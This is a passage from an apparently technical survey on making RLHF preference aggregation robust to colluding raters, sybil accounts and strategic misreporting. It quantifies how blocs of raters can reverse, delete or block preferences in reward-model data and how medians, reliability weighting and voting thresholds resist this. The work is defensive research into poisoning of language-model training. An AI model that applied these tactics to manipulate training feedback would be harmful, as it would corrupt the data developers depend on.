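A reward model partly makes up for thin data by combining similar comparisons. Suppose the training data contains thousands of comparisons that differ in the same respect, each with three randomly assigned raters and $p = 0.7$. Trained on single votes, the model would learn a gap of 0.85 with no bloc and 0.24 with a bloc of 20%. Trained on majorities of three, it would learn gaps of 1.29 and 0.36. Taking the majority enlarges both gaps by about half, but the bloc removes 72% of the gap with either method.

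Even under random assignment, a bloc has more influence if its members label more comparisons than other raters do. For *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, 56 contractors supplied the training data, and the busiest five supplied about half. If those five were equally busy and two of them had colluded, the pair would have supplied about 20% of the data while making up under 4% of the contractors.

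### When raters choose what to judge

A bloc that picks its own comparisons can put all of its votes where they can change the majority. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) proved in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* that if each comparison receives at most $r$ honest votes, more than $r$ colluding accounts can make the majority wrong on every comparison. They need only vote for the wrong answer everywhere, and this works even if honest raters never make mistakes.

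If raters can choose which comparisons they judge, four coordinated accounts can outvote the three honest votes on a comparison, whether the platform has a thousand honest raters or a million. If three raters are instead assigned to each comparison at random, four equally active accounts among a thousand would cast two of the three votes on only about one comparison in 21,000.

In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) study platforms, such as social media, that have far more items than honest people can review. They conclude that the median is ill-suited to these platforms because one malicious voter can set the score of any item that nobody else has scored. They cap each voter's influence instead.

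Chatbot feedback is an extreme case of this, because a user who writes a prompt and clicks on one of two answers is normally the only person who sees that pair. A company could show the pair to other people before training on it, and random assignment would then apply to their votes. But it would have to pay for the extra judgments, and people's private conversations may not be suitable to share.

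### Graded scores and filters for agreement

Some developers ask raters how strongly they prefer a response, as well as which one they prefer. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, used a scale from −3, where Response 1 is much better, to 3, where Response 2 is much better. The scale has no zero because they wanted raters to look for small differences rather than choose neither response.

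Grades keep some of the information that a majority label loses. In one training method that Wang and colleagues tested, a "much better" comparison counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. This weighting raised the reward model's score on a standard benchmark from 91.5 to 92.7. It should also limit the damage from reversing a close comparison, if the combined grade stays small.

But grades also let a rater exaggerate, and the median protects the direction of a preference from this better than the average does. If two honest raters report −1 and a sybil reports 3, the average is 0.33 in favour of Response 2, while the median is still −1. A plain vote gives the same protection, since the sybil has only one vote out of three, however strong a preference it claims.

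Honest raters also use scales differently. One person's 60 out of 100 may be another's 85, so with three raters the median can depend on who was assigned to the comparison. *PEBS* (2026) estimates a shift and a stretch for each rater, and pulls these estimates towards the group's for raters with little data. This makes honest scores easier to compare, but a bloc of coordinated raters can still put the wrong response first.

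For each comparison, HelpSteer2-Preference averaged the three most similar grades and rounded the result, instead of taking a plain median. It dropped the comparison if those three grades spanned more than two points, which removed 10% of the tasks. It also left out the 22% of samples whose rounded average was zero.

This rule works well against a bloc when the honest raters agree. If three honest raters report −2, −2 and −1 and two sybils report 3, the rule discards both sybils and returns −2, whereas the median is −1. It works less well when honest raters are spread out, because the sybils' coordinated grades can then be closer together than the honest ones. Suppose the honest raters report −3, −1 and 1, and both sybils report 2. The three most similar grades are 1, 2 and 2, so the rule discards the two honest grades for Response 1 as outliers and returns 2. The median would be 1, which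 also favours the wrong response, but more weakly.

For the same reason, high agreement after filtering is poor evidence that the remaining reports are honest. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It rose from 0.49 for the raw grades to 0.88 after all the filtering. This rise is useful evidence that the filter removed careless reports, but identical reports from a bloc would also have raised kappa.

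Dropping disputed comparisons also gives a small bloc a second way to attack. With three raters, a single sybil can't outvote two honest people who both report 2, but it can report −3 and get the comparison removed. In HelpSteer3-Preference, a rater could also mark both responses as invalid, and Wang and colleagues removed any sample with even one such mark. With five randomly assigned raters, a bloc of 10% would have at least one member on 41% of comparisons and could delete up to that many. If it deleted only those going against it, the remaining data would lean its way even with no false preferences in it. An account that kept marking good answers as invalid should be easy to spot, but one that did so only on a narrow subject might not be.

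Suppose that honest raters all agree, and that the developer keeps a comparison only if its three raters are unanimous. A bloc making up 30% of raters would then reverse 2.7% of comparisons, down from 21.6% under majority rule, but it could cause the developer to discard another 63%.

### Estimating how reliable each rater is

All of these rules count every rater equally. If the developer knows who cast each vote, it can try to work out which raters deserve more weight. The standard method comes from a 1979 paper by Philip Dawid and Allan Skene. It assumes that each comparison has a true answer, which nobody observes, and alternates between two steps:

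1. Taking the current best guesses at the answers, usually from a majority vote, it estimates how often each rater chooses A when the answer is A, and when the answer is B.
2. Taking those error rates, it recalculates the probability of each answer, and gives accurate raters more say.

The steps repeat until the estimates settle. In the simplest version, a rater is right with the same probability $q$ on every comparison, and the best weight for that rater's vote is $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% rater outvotes five 60% raters. A rater who guesses at random gets a weight of zero. A rater who is right 10% of the time gets −2.20, so the method treats each of their votes as evidence for the response they voted against.

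A model that estimates each rater's reliability can cope with a lone saboteur better than a majority can. *BayesJudge* (2026) added a rater who always answered A to a simulation of 1,000 comparisons with two human raters and two AI judges. Its model, a Bayesian relative of Dawid and Skene's, inferred that this rater's answers were unrelated to the truth, and its uncertainty about the comparisons barely changed.

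Huang and colleagues applied the approach to language-model training. Their method estimates each rater's reliability, infers the preferred response and gives comparisons more weight when reliable raters agree. With equally reliable raters, a 5–0 vote counts about 1.7 times as much as a 3–2 vote. On MultiPref, the method classed 29% of comparisons as ties, up from 12% under equal voting, and left them out. A language model trained this way won 46.6% of its match-ups on a benchmark of hard prompts, compared with 43.7% for ordinary DPO. With a stronger starting model, the method lowered the win rate from 78.2% to 77.1%. The experiments tested honest inconsistency and did not include a coordinated group of raters.

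When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent raters from a dataset of harm judgments, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. Honest raters with unusual taste also risk being judged unreliable, because a method that assumes one true answer counts their dissent as error.

### When the bad raters agree with each other

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that raters err independently once the true answer is fixed, which is not true of raters in a bloc. Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, note that the model covers colluding raters only if they give the wrong answer every time. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of the field, also describes collusion as especially damaging to methods that rely on independence.

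If three honest raters answer every comparison correctly and four sybils answer every one incorrectly, the method starts with the wrong answers because it starts from the majority. It then estimates that the sybils are always right and the honest raters always wrong. In the next round, it reverses the honest raters' votes and counts them as further support for the sybils' answers. Jagabathula and colleagues proved that this method fails whenever the majority fails in this way.

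A smaller bloc can first gain weight by answering most comparisons correctly. Suppose its members give the right answer on 95 comparisons out of 100 and lie on the five they care about. If the method estimates their accuracy correctly, it gives each of them a weight of 2.94, compared with 1.39 for an honest rater who is 80% accurate. Each lie then counts for more than two honest votes, because the method treats a rater as equally reliable on every subject.

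In simulations, weighting votes by rater reliability can be less accurate than taking a plain majority. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) mixed 40 ordinary workers and 5 experts with up to 40 saboteurs. The weighted vote fell below the majority vote once saboteurs made up about 30% of the pool. Two probabilistic methods stayed accurate until the saboteurs' share reached about 35%, though their results began to vary more from run to run.

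Several researchers have tried to allow for collusion. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes Bradley-Terry models that multiply the reward gap by a trust value $w_j$ for each rater:

$$P(\text{rater } j \text{ prefers A}) = \sigma\big(w_j\,(r_A - r_B)\big).$$

A negative trust value $w_j$ means that rater $j$ systematically prefers the worse response. But if we reverse the sign of every trust value and every reward, their products stay the same, and so do all the predictions. We therefore can't tell from the votes alone which of two opposed groups is honest. The developer has to make a further assumption, for example that most raters are honest, or check some answers independently.

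Kleindessner and Awasthi made the assumption precise. If raters $j$ and $k$ have error rates $\varepsilon_j$ and $\varepsilon_k$, they agree with probability

$$1 - \varepsilon_j - \varepsilon_k + 2\varepsilon_j\varepsilon_k + 2c_{jk},$$

where $c_{jk}$ measures how far their chances of error rise and fall together from one comparison to the next. It is zero if either of them is equally error-prone on every comparison, as the simple model assumes. The algorithm searches for a group of at least $n/2 + 2$ of the $n$ raters whose errors are unrelated to anyone else's and who are right more often than not. If such a group exists, only one set of error rates fits the agreement rates, however the remaining raters collude. If only half of the raters qualify, two different solutions can fit equally well, each with a different half as the reliable one. The limit of one half therefore returns, and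 it now applies to the raters on the whole project. A bloc that outnumbers the honest raters on one subject can still be a minority of all raters, and its record elsewhere can count against it.

Collusion takes fewer accounts than this suggests when each comparison has few honest votes. Jagabathula and colleagues considered every rule that chooses labels from the votes alone. Suppose 30 honest raters who make no mistakes each vote on one of ten comparisons, so that each comparison gets three honest votes. Thirty sybils can copy their voting pattern with every answer reversed. Nothing in the votes then distinguishes the honest group from the sybils, so no such rule can do better than guess, and in the worst case at least five of the ten labels are wrong.

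That is still far less damage than four accounts can do to a majority vote. Jagabathula and colleagues also give a rule that comes within a constant factor of this limit if honest raters are always right. For each disputed comparison, the rule gives one penalty to a rater on each side, spreading the penalties as evenly as it can. It then picks the answer of whichever of those two raters has fewer penalties in total. Four accounts that dispute a thousand comparisons have to share a thousand penalties, while the many honest raters on the other side have only a few each. On five real datasets, simply removing up to ten of the most penalised raters improved the accuracy of standard methods by 9.8% on average.

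All of these methods need a long enough record for each rater. *Analysis of Minimax Error Rate for Crowdsourcing* (2018) simulated 100 workers and 1,000 tasks and found that Dawid and Skene's method performed hardly better than chance when workers labelled only two or ten items each. Grouping similar workers and estimating one error rate per group kept accuracy high. Huang and colleagues saw the same weakness in MultiPref, where the raters with the lowest reliability scores were mainly people who had labelled very little. New sybils would also have short records, but a developer who distrusted all such accounts would lose honest newcomers too.

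Methods that compare raters with each other also need them to have judged the same items. In experiments on real data, Kleindessner and Awasthi used only pairs of workers with at least three or ten tasks in common. If MultiPref had assigned its comparisons evenly and at random, two raters would have 2.4 comparisons in common on average. In HelpSteer3-Preference, even with five raters on every comparison, the average would be 0.02. To compare two raters with no comparisons in common, a developer would have to predict how each would have judged the other's comparisons.

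## Taking a median over raters' reward functions

A reward function fitted to one rater's comparisons predicts how that rater would judge any other comparison, including ones that only other raters saw. A developer could therefore fit a separate reward function to each rater and combine the functions instead of the votes. The developer could then take a median even if every comparison had only one label.

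### One rater against an average

Suppose that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of features, so that a reward function is a list of weights. The simplest way to combine the lists is to average them, but this gives raters a reason to lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two responses and two features. Response A has the feature values (0.5, 0.5) and response B has (0.75, 0). Rater 1's weights are (1, 0) and rater 2's are (0, 1). If both are honest, the average weights are (0.5, 0.5), and A beats B by 0.5 to 0.375. But rater 1 can pretend to dislike the second feature by answering comparisons as if their weights were (1, −1). The average then becomes (0.5, 0), and B wins by 0.375 to 0.25. Rater 1 benefits from the lie because, by their true weights, B is worth 0.75 and A only 0.5.

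They also proved that a single strategic rater can almost completely ruin the result of Pessimistic Social Welfare, an existing method that maximises the raters' average reward. Suppose ten raters care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 0.1, and an eleventh slightly prefers a response that is useless to the others. That response happens to rhyme. Nobody cares about rhyme, but the eleventh rater claims to give it the largest weight the method allows, 1. The other ten raters' weights on accuracy also add up to only 1, so the rhyming response can win. This attack fails against a median of the weights, because ten of the eleven raters give rhyme a weight of 0.

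Ordinary reward modelling is vulnerable to similar lies. When raters differ in unobserved ways, the reward model ranks responses much as a Borda count does, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that raters can then have an incentive to misreport.

### The cost of ruling out lies altogether

A rule is *strategyproof* if no single participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that when there are three or more possible outcomes and voters may rank them in any order, a strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance must either follow the same voter every time or choose only between two fixed outcomes.

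Kleine Buening and colleagues applied this theorem to RLHF by treating each possible response as a candidate. They proved that with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method can do $k$ times worse than the best *policy*, where a policy is the model's way of choosing responses. Suppose a method always follows the same one of 100 raters. Response A is worth 1 to that rater and nothing to the rest, while response B is worth 0.99 to that rater and 1 to everyone else. The method chooses A, with a total value of 1, although B's total is almost 100. More data would not help, because this loss occurs even when every rater's reward function is known. Choosing at random among raters doesn't improve the worst case either.

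The theorem does not apply to a majority vote between two responses, but a language model can write far more than two to a prompt. To get a better guarantee, the developer has to restrict what raters can want or what the model can do.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that they call the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum-likelihood estimate, is the list of weights that makes a rater's answers most probable. The method has four steps:

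1. For each rater $i$, the developer fits a Bradley-Terry model to that rater's comparisons alone, which gives the estimate $\hat\theta_i$.
2. The developer draws a confidence set $C_i$ around the estimate. It contains every list of weights that is reasonably consistent with the rater's answers.
3. The developer picks one list from each rater's set and takes the coordinate-wise median. Doing this for every possible combination gives a set $\mathscr{C}$ of possible medians.
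4. For each policy, the developer finds the lowest average reward that any median in $\mathscr{C}$ would give it. The policy for which this worst case is best wins:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\theta\in\mathscr{C}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\theta\cdot\phi(s,\pi(s))\big].$$

Here $\phi(s,\pi(s))$ stands for the features of the response that policy $\pi$ gives to prompt $s$. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per rater, the radius of each confidence set is of order

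$$\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that some rater's true weights lie outside their set. The sets are wider in directions in which the rater's comparisons varied little.

Suppose three raters' estimated weights on brevity are 0.8, 0.3 and −0.5, each with a margin of error of 0.2. The median could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5. All these values are positive, so the model should be brief. With a margin of 0.4, the median could be anything from −0.1 to 0.7. Either brevity or length might now have a negative reward, so keeping brevity at a neutral value of zero gives the best worst case.

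This method escapes the impossibility result by making the *hyperrectangle assumption*, which requires the average feature values that policies can reach to form a box. The model can then change any feature without affecting the others. If each feature runs from −1 to 1, the best policy sets a feature to 1 if its weight is positive and to −1 if its weight is negative. Only the sign of each median matters, so the method amounts to a majority vote on whether the model should have more or less of each feature.

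A rater who wants more of a feature has no reason to lie in such a vote. If the median is already positive, the rater has what they want. If it is negative, reporting a different positive weight can't make it positive. The method is therefore exactly strategyproof when the developer knows the reported weights. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that ordinary RLHF also approaches a strategyproof issue-by-issue vote if raters always pick the response they prefer. When their choices are partly random, as in the Bradley-Terry model, raters can manipulate how strong their preferences appear.

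In practice the developer has to estimate the weights, and an error can flip a sign. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a rater's gain from misreporting is at most

$$\text{const}\cdot\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater therefore halves the bound. The factor $\kappa_i$ measures how badly rater $i$'s comparisons cover the directions in which a policy could move. It must account for every possible policy, because a lie could lead to any of them.

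A second theorem limits how far the chosen policy falls short of the best average reward when raters are honest. The shortfall is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} + k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures coverage of the best policy only. The first term rests on a claim that the median approaches the average as more raters join. That is true if their weights are spread symmetrically, but not in general. If 60% of raters give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it 1, the median is −0.1 and the average is 0.34, however many raters there are.

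The second term grows with the number of raters unless each rater also labels more. Ignoring logarithms and coverage, it is as small as the first only when $n$ is about $k^3$, or 64,000 comparisons per rater with 40 raters. The real requirement may be much lower. A median can't move further than the largest single change among its inputs, so the factor $k$ may come from the method of proof.

### Whether real datasets meet the assumptions

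The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. Of its assumptions, linear rewards are the easiest to satisfy. The last layer of a reward model is a weighted sum of features computed by the rest of the network, so a developer could freeze the rest and fit only that layer for each rater. A model the size of LLaMA-7B would need 4,096 weights per rater. Weights for ten hand-picked features would be far easier to estimate, but the reward model would then ignore every quality those features don't measure.

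The number of comparisons per rater is a harder problem. The table gives $\sqrt{d/n}$, the main term in the bound on lying, for the average rater in four datasets.

| Dataset | Comparisons per rater | $\sqrt{d/n}$, 10 features | $\sqrt{d/n}$, 4,096 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | about 5,000 to 30,000 | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| MultiPref | 184 | 0.23 | 4.7 |
| *HelpSteer2* | at most 53 | at least 0.43 | at least 8.8 |
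| HelpSteer3-Preference | at most 32 | at least 0.56 | at least 11 |

InstructGPT does best because a few contractors did all the work, each ranking about 825 sets of responses. Its figures overstate how well it does, though, because the pairs from one ranking are not independent.

The table also leaves out a constant that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. It is about 5 if rewards run from −1 to 1, and about 150 if they run from −5 to 5. The constant grows because a rater who nearly always picks the same side gives little information about how strongly they prefer it. To offset the rise from 5 to 150, each rater would have to label almost 900 times as many comparisons. On MultiPref, the bound is above 1 even with ten features and rewards from −1 to 1, before allowing for coverage. No lie could gain more than 2 with rewards in that range, so the guarantee rules out very little.

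Coverage fails outright when a rater has fewer comparisons than there are features, because some directions then have no data. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that raters can't worsen their own coverage, since it depends on the pairs they see and not on their answers. This is true of contractors who label what the developer sends them, but chatbot users can affect their coverage because they write their own prompts.

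The hyperrectangle assumption is the least realistic. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, points out that a highly helpful response may unavoidably carry some risk of harm. If so, the model can't set helpfulness and harmlessness independently.

Without the box, one rater can gain by lying even if the developer knows every weight exactly. Suppose the model can give only two responses. A scores 2 for accuracy and 2 for warmth, while B scores 3 for accuracy and 0 for warmth. Three raters have accuracy and warmth weights of (1, 0.4), (0.5, 0.8) and (3, 0.9). The medians are 1 and 0.8, so A wins by 3.6 to 3. But rater 1 prefers B, which is worth 3 to them against 2.8 for A. If rater 1 claims an accuracy weight of 3, the medians become 3 and 0.8, and B wins by 9 to 7.6. Rater 3 also prefers B, so a plain vote between the responses would have chosen B even if every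 rater were honest.

With ordinary RLHF's penalty for drift, the best policy is no longer at a corner of the box, so the size of each median matters as well as its sign. A rater whose weight is the median can then gain by exaggerating it.

### Raters' aims on a single scale

The idea that a median gives raters no reason to lie goes back to Hervé Moulin, who published the main result in 1980. It concerns outcomes on a line and raters with *single-peaked* preferences, meaning each rater has an ideal value and likes other values less the further they are from it in either direction. If five raters' ideals are 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7, the median is 4. The rater whose ideal is 6 would like a higher result, but reporting 7 changes nothing, and reporting less than 4 lowers the median.

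The median is also *group-strategyproof*, meaning that no group of raters can misreport in a way that leaves all its members better off. To raise the median above 4, at least one rater whose ideal is 4 or lower has to report a value above 4, and that rater would like the new result less.

With an even number of raters, taking the midpoint of the two middle reports can let a rater gain by misreporting. If two raters have ideals 0 and 1, the first can report −1 and get exactly 0. Always taking the lower of the two middle reports removes this incentive, as does adding one fixed, fictitious report. Moulin showed that medians with such added "phantom" reports are the only strategyproof rules on a line that treat raters equally and never choose a value when everyone prefers another.

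All of this assumes that raters care about the value of the median. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, instead studied raters who want the developer to select their own report. Each rater states a probability that one response is better, and the developer uses the median. If everyone else reports 0.6, a rater who believes 0.9 can be selected only by reporting 0.6 too. Hao and Duan proved that reports then converge on a common value, which can be any number between 0 and 1 and need not match any rater's opinion. A platform that pays or retains raters for agreeing with the median gives them much the same incentive.

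In a later paper, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) acknowledge Moulin's result but object to the median for a different reason, that it never gives full weight to the most accurate rater, even when all are honest. Their alternative multiplies a rater's weight after each round by $1-\alpha e$, where $e$ is the rater's average squared error and $\alpha$ is a small constant. Reporting one's real belief minimises the expected squared error, so raters can expect to keep more weight by being honest. In a simulation with five raters, the most accurate one held over 90% of the weight after 500 rounds. But the method requires the developer to learn the right answer afterwards, such as whether a road was congested, and most comparisons between chatbot responses have no such answer. In the paper's fine-tuning experiments, which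 involved detecting busy radio channels, the median was the best of the existing methods.

### Coalitions in two dimensions

With two or more features, the coordinate-wise median is still strategyproof for raters who judge a result by its straight-line distance from their ideal, but it is no longer group-strategyproof.

Suppose five raters each have an ideal amount of citations and of humour, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Their ideals are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0), (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). In each coordinate the values are 0, 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, so the median is (0, 0), at a distance of 1 from each of the first two raters' ideals. Neither can bring it closer alone, because the other four reports include three zeros in the coordinate where the median differs from that rater's ideal. But if both report (1, 1), the values in each coordinate become 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, and the median moves to (0.5, 0.5).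 This reduces their distance from the median to about 0.71, but leaves the two raters who wanted (0, 0) worse off.

The two allies traded votes. The one who wanted citations supported humour in return for the other's support on citations, and each got half of what they wanted.

The Pessimistic Median of MLEs has the same weakness, even under its own assumptions and with perfect estimates. Let five raters have these weights:

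| Rater | Citations | Humour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 |

Both medians are −0.1, so the policy sets both features to −1, and raters 1 and 2 each get a reward of −0.9. If both report (1, 1), both medians become 1, the policy sets both features to 1, and each of them gets 0.9. If only rater 1 reported (1, 1), the policy would set humour to 1 and citations to −1, and rater 1's reward would fall to −1.1. The theorem on misreporting covers only this last case, where one rater lies and the other reports stay the same.

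No better rule is available for raters who care about straight-line distance. Tang, Yu and Zhao (2018) proved in *Characterization of Group-Strategyproof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Strictly Convex Space* that, in two or more dimensions, a dictatorship is the only deterministic rule that no coalition can game and that returns the common report when all raters agree. A dictatorship always returns the same rater's report, so with $n$ raters its total distance from everyone's ideals can be $n-1$ times the minimum. Randomness helps only slightly. If a randomized rule meets the same two conditions and also shifts its result whenever all reports shift together, the result must lie on the line between two fixed raters' reports.

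A developer who wants to treat raters equally therefore has to accept some risk of vote trading. The risk depends on whether raters can find each other and roughly predict how the others will vote. Contractors who share a chat room could find each other more easily than anonymous users.

### Which median, and along which axes

If the developer only asks for ordinary strategyproofness, the coordinate-wise median is the best choice by one standard measure. This measure is the total distance from the raters' ideals to the chosen point, divided by the smallest total that any point could achieve. The geometric median achieves the smallest total, so the ratio shows how much a rule gives up to be strategyproof. No strategyproof rule that uses no randomness and ignores who sent which report has a smaller worst-case ratio than the coordinate-wise median. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism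 for strategyproof facility location* (2020) proved this for odd numbers of raters in a plane. Jia's *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (September 2026) extended the result to three or more raters and any number of dimensions.

That worst case is at most $\sqrt{6\sqrt3-8}$, or about 1.55, in any number of dimensions. Getting honest reports therefore adds at most 55% to the total distance. The increase can be far smaller: for the five ideal points in the citations example, the coordinate-wise median's total is 2.71 and the minimum is 2.64.

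Rules that take into account who sent each report can sometimes do better. With four raters in three or more dimensions, counting one chosen rater twice lowers the worst-case ratio from at least 1.49 to 1.41. Jia proved that this advantage disappears as the number of raters grows.

Jia's proof also shows that the developer has little choice among strategyproof rules that ignore raters' identities, follow unanimous reports, move with the reports when they all shift together, and limit how far any single rater can move the result. Any such rule must pick a fixed rank, such as the third lowest value, separately along each of a fixed set of perpendicular axes, so the developer chooses only the ranks and the axes.

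The median can depend on the choice of axes. In the citations example, the developer could have measured the total of citations and humour and the difference between them. The five totals are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1, with a median of 1. The differences are 1, −1, 0, 0 and 0, with a median of 0. A total of 1 and a difference of 0 give the point (0.5, 0.5), so honest reports now produce the result that the two allies previously had to lie to get. A reward model's internal features have no natural axes, and rotating them would change this median without changing an ordinary linear reward model's predictions.

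The geometric median doesn't depend on the choice of axes, but it is not strategyproof. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism* points out that a rater who exaggerates directly away from the current result changes nothing, because a report pulls with the same strength at any distance. To move the result, a lie has to change the direction of the pull. In *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) give an example with three raters in which a rater who reports honestly ends up almost 1.15 times as far from their ideal as they would with the best lie. They also proved that this factor can be arbitrarily large in other cases.

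Those cases arise only when the rater's ideal lies in a very particular place. If many raters' reports come independently from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions, the limit on what a rater can gain by lying depends on how much harder the other reports make it to move the median in some directions than in others. If the median is equally easy to move in every direction, lying gains nothing. If it is four times as hard to move in the hardest direction as in the easiest, the limit is between 25% and 300%.

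The loose directions are the ones on which raters are most polarised, so a strategic rater gains by overstating their views there. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn of a vicious cycle in which overstatement makes the reports look even more polarised, which increases the gain from overstating, until raters in effect vote only on the most divisive question. Rescaling the dimensions before taking the median can remove the incentive, but the researchers leave open how to find the right scaling.

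### One person with many accounts

Vote trading needs allies who want different things, but a person who runs 50 accounts wants the same thing on all of them, so strategyproofness does limit what that person can gain by lying. In Jia's argument, all 50 accounts start by reporting the person's real ideal, then switch to false reports one at a time. Each switch is a lie by a single account, so under a strategyproof rule it can't bring the result closer to the ideal, and neither can all 50 switches together. The geometric median lacks this protection. In simulations by El-Mhamdi and colleagues, 5,000 strategic voters who shared a single target and together held 1% of the voting power gained more by lying when the other votes were more uneven.

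But this person doesn't need to lie. If a company wants a chatbot to recommend its products, its accounts can state that preference sincerely, and a strategyproof rule will count all 50 accounts. Strategyproofness compares honest and dishonest reports from a fixed set of accounts, so it doesn't cover what someone gains by opening more of them.

Under the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, every account contributes one reward function, so the bloc share $b$ is a share of accounts. Accounts that label more comparisons get no extra weight. The five contractors who supplied half of WebGPT's data would have had five votes out of 56. But a new account with a few dozen comparisons also counts as much as one with thousands. If 70% of honest raters want more of a feature, a bloc still needs only 29% of all accounts to reverse the result.

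Blocking a result can take even fewer accounts, because the method chooses a neutral value when it can't be sure of the median's sign. Suppose we treat each weight's margin of error separately, and 60 of 100 honest raters clearly want more of a feature, 20 clearly want less, and 20 have margins that include zero. The method favors the feature only if more than half of all raters clearly want more of it. A bloc would need 61 accounts to reverse the decision, but 21 are enough to make it neutral. Accounts that label almost nothing work as well as accounts that vote against the feature, because their margins are so wide that they count as unclear.

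The same caution protects rare subjects. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 raters ever judge answers about a certain medicine, and 30 of those 100 are sybils, which can be enough to reverse the preference in an ordinary reward model. Under this method, the result stays neutral because the other 900 raters have no clear weight on the medicine. The sybils would need more than half of all 1,000 accounts to set the result, but the honest raters who know the right answer would need the same majority.

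## Voting rules that protect a status quo against sybils

Under the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, a bloc can prevent a result more easily than it can force one. A small group of voting researchers has designed rules around the same asymmetry. They study online communities that can't remove all their fake members, and their rules protect the status quo in every vote.

### Why the status quo is on the ballot

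In a yes/no vote on one proposal, voting no keeps things as they are. In *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, Shapiro and Talmon (2019) argue that voters often lose this option when the ballot lists several proposals. They repeat an example from Richelson in which nine people rank the proposals A, B and C and the status quo S. Three people rank them A, S, B, C, four rank them C, S, A, B, and two rank them B, S, C, A. C has the most first-place votes, but five people prefer the status quo to C, and even more prefer it to A or to B.

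Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, use the status quo as a defence against sybils. They cite an earlier result by Conitzer that if a voting rule has no default and extra accounts must never help the person who opens them, the rule has to pick a winner at random whenever the voters are not unanimous. A rule with a status quo can fall back on it instead of choosing at random.

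A voting rule that protects a status quo against sybils can be judged on two properties, *safety* and *liveness*. A rule is safe if it changes the status quo only when an ordinary vote among the honest voters alone could have produced the same change. It is live if the honest voters can bring about any change by voting together, whatever the sybils do. Safety is of little use without liveness, because a rule that never changes anything is perfectly safe. Liveness is a weak requirement, because a rule can satisfy it even if the honest voters need to be unanimous.

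### The one-third limit

Suppose that sybils cast a share $b$ of all votes on a proposal, and that the proposal passes if its share of the votes exceeds some threshold. The worst case for safety is that every sybil votes yes. If honest voters don't have a majority for the proposal, at most half of them vote yes as well, so the yes votes make up at most

$$b + \frac{1-b}{2} = \frac{1+b}{2}.$$

The lowest safe threshold is therefore $(1+b)/2$. With any lower threshold, the sybils could pass a proposal that slightly less than half of the honest voters support.

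The worst case for liveness is that every sybil votes no. Even if all honest voters vote yes, they supply only $1-b$ of the votes, which has to exceed the threshold:

$$1-b > \frac{1+b}{2}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad b < \frac{1}{3}.$$

With a third or more of the votes, sybils can veto every change, though they still can't force one.

| Sybil share $b$ | Safe threshold | Honest support needed if all sybils vote no |
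|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52.5% | 55.3% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 61.1% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 92.9% |
| 1/3 | 66.7% | impossible |

A plain majority vote is live for any $b$ below one half, but it isn't safe against even one sybil. Safety must hold however honest voters are divided, and when they are evenly split, one sybil can decide the result. The median's breakdown point of one half doesn't measure this kind of safety.

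Raising the threshold for change above a simple majority makes it harder for sybils to force a change but easier for them to block one. If 70% of honest voters are on one side, a sybil bloc needs 29% of all votes to defeat them in a simple majority vote, whether those voters want the change or oppose it. With a 60% threshold, the bloc needs 43% to force a change that those voters oppose, but only 14% to block one that they want.

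The developer needs to know $b$ to choose the threshold. Shahaf and colleagues suggest drawing voters at random, checking whether each is genuine and adding a margin of safety. If a check of 200 accounts finds ten fakes, the estimate is 5% and a 95% upper limit is just over 8%, so a threshold of just over 54% should be safe. This works only if the check can detect sybils. The account dealers AlgorithmWatch's reporters met borrowed real people's identity papers, and a quick look at a profile might not expose the resulting accounts. Sybils can also cast a larger share of the votes than their share of accounts.

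A fixed threshold of two thirds requires no estimate of the sybil share. In general, a threshold $\tau$ is safe up to a sybil share of $2\tau-1$ and live below $1-\tau$, and at two thirds both limits equal one third. However, the fixed threshold makes changes harder to pass when there are few sybils. If 10% of the votes come from sybils who all vote no, a change needs support from 74% of honest voters instead of 61%.

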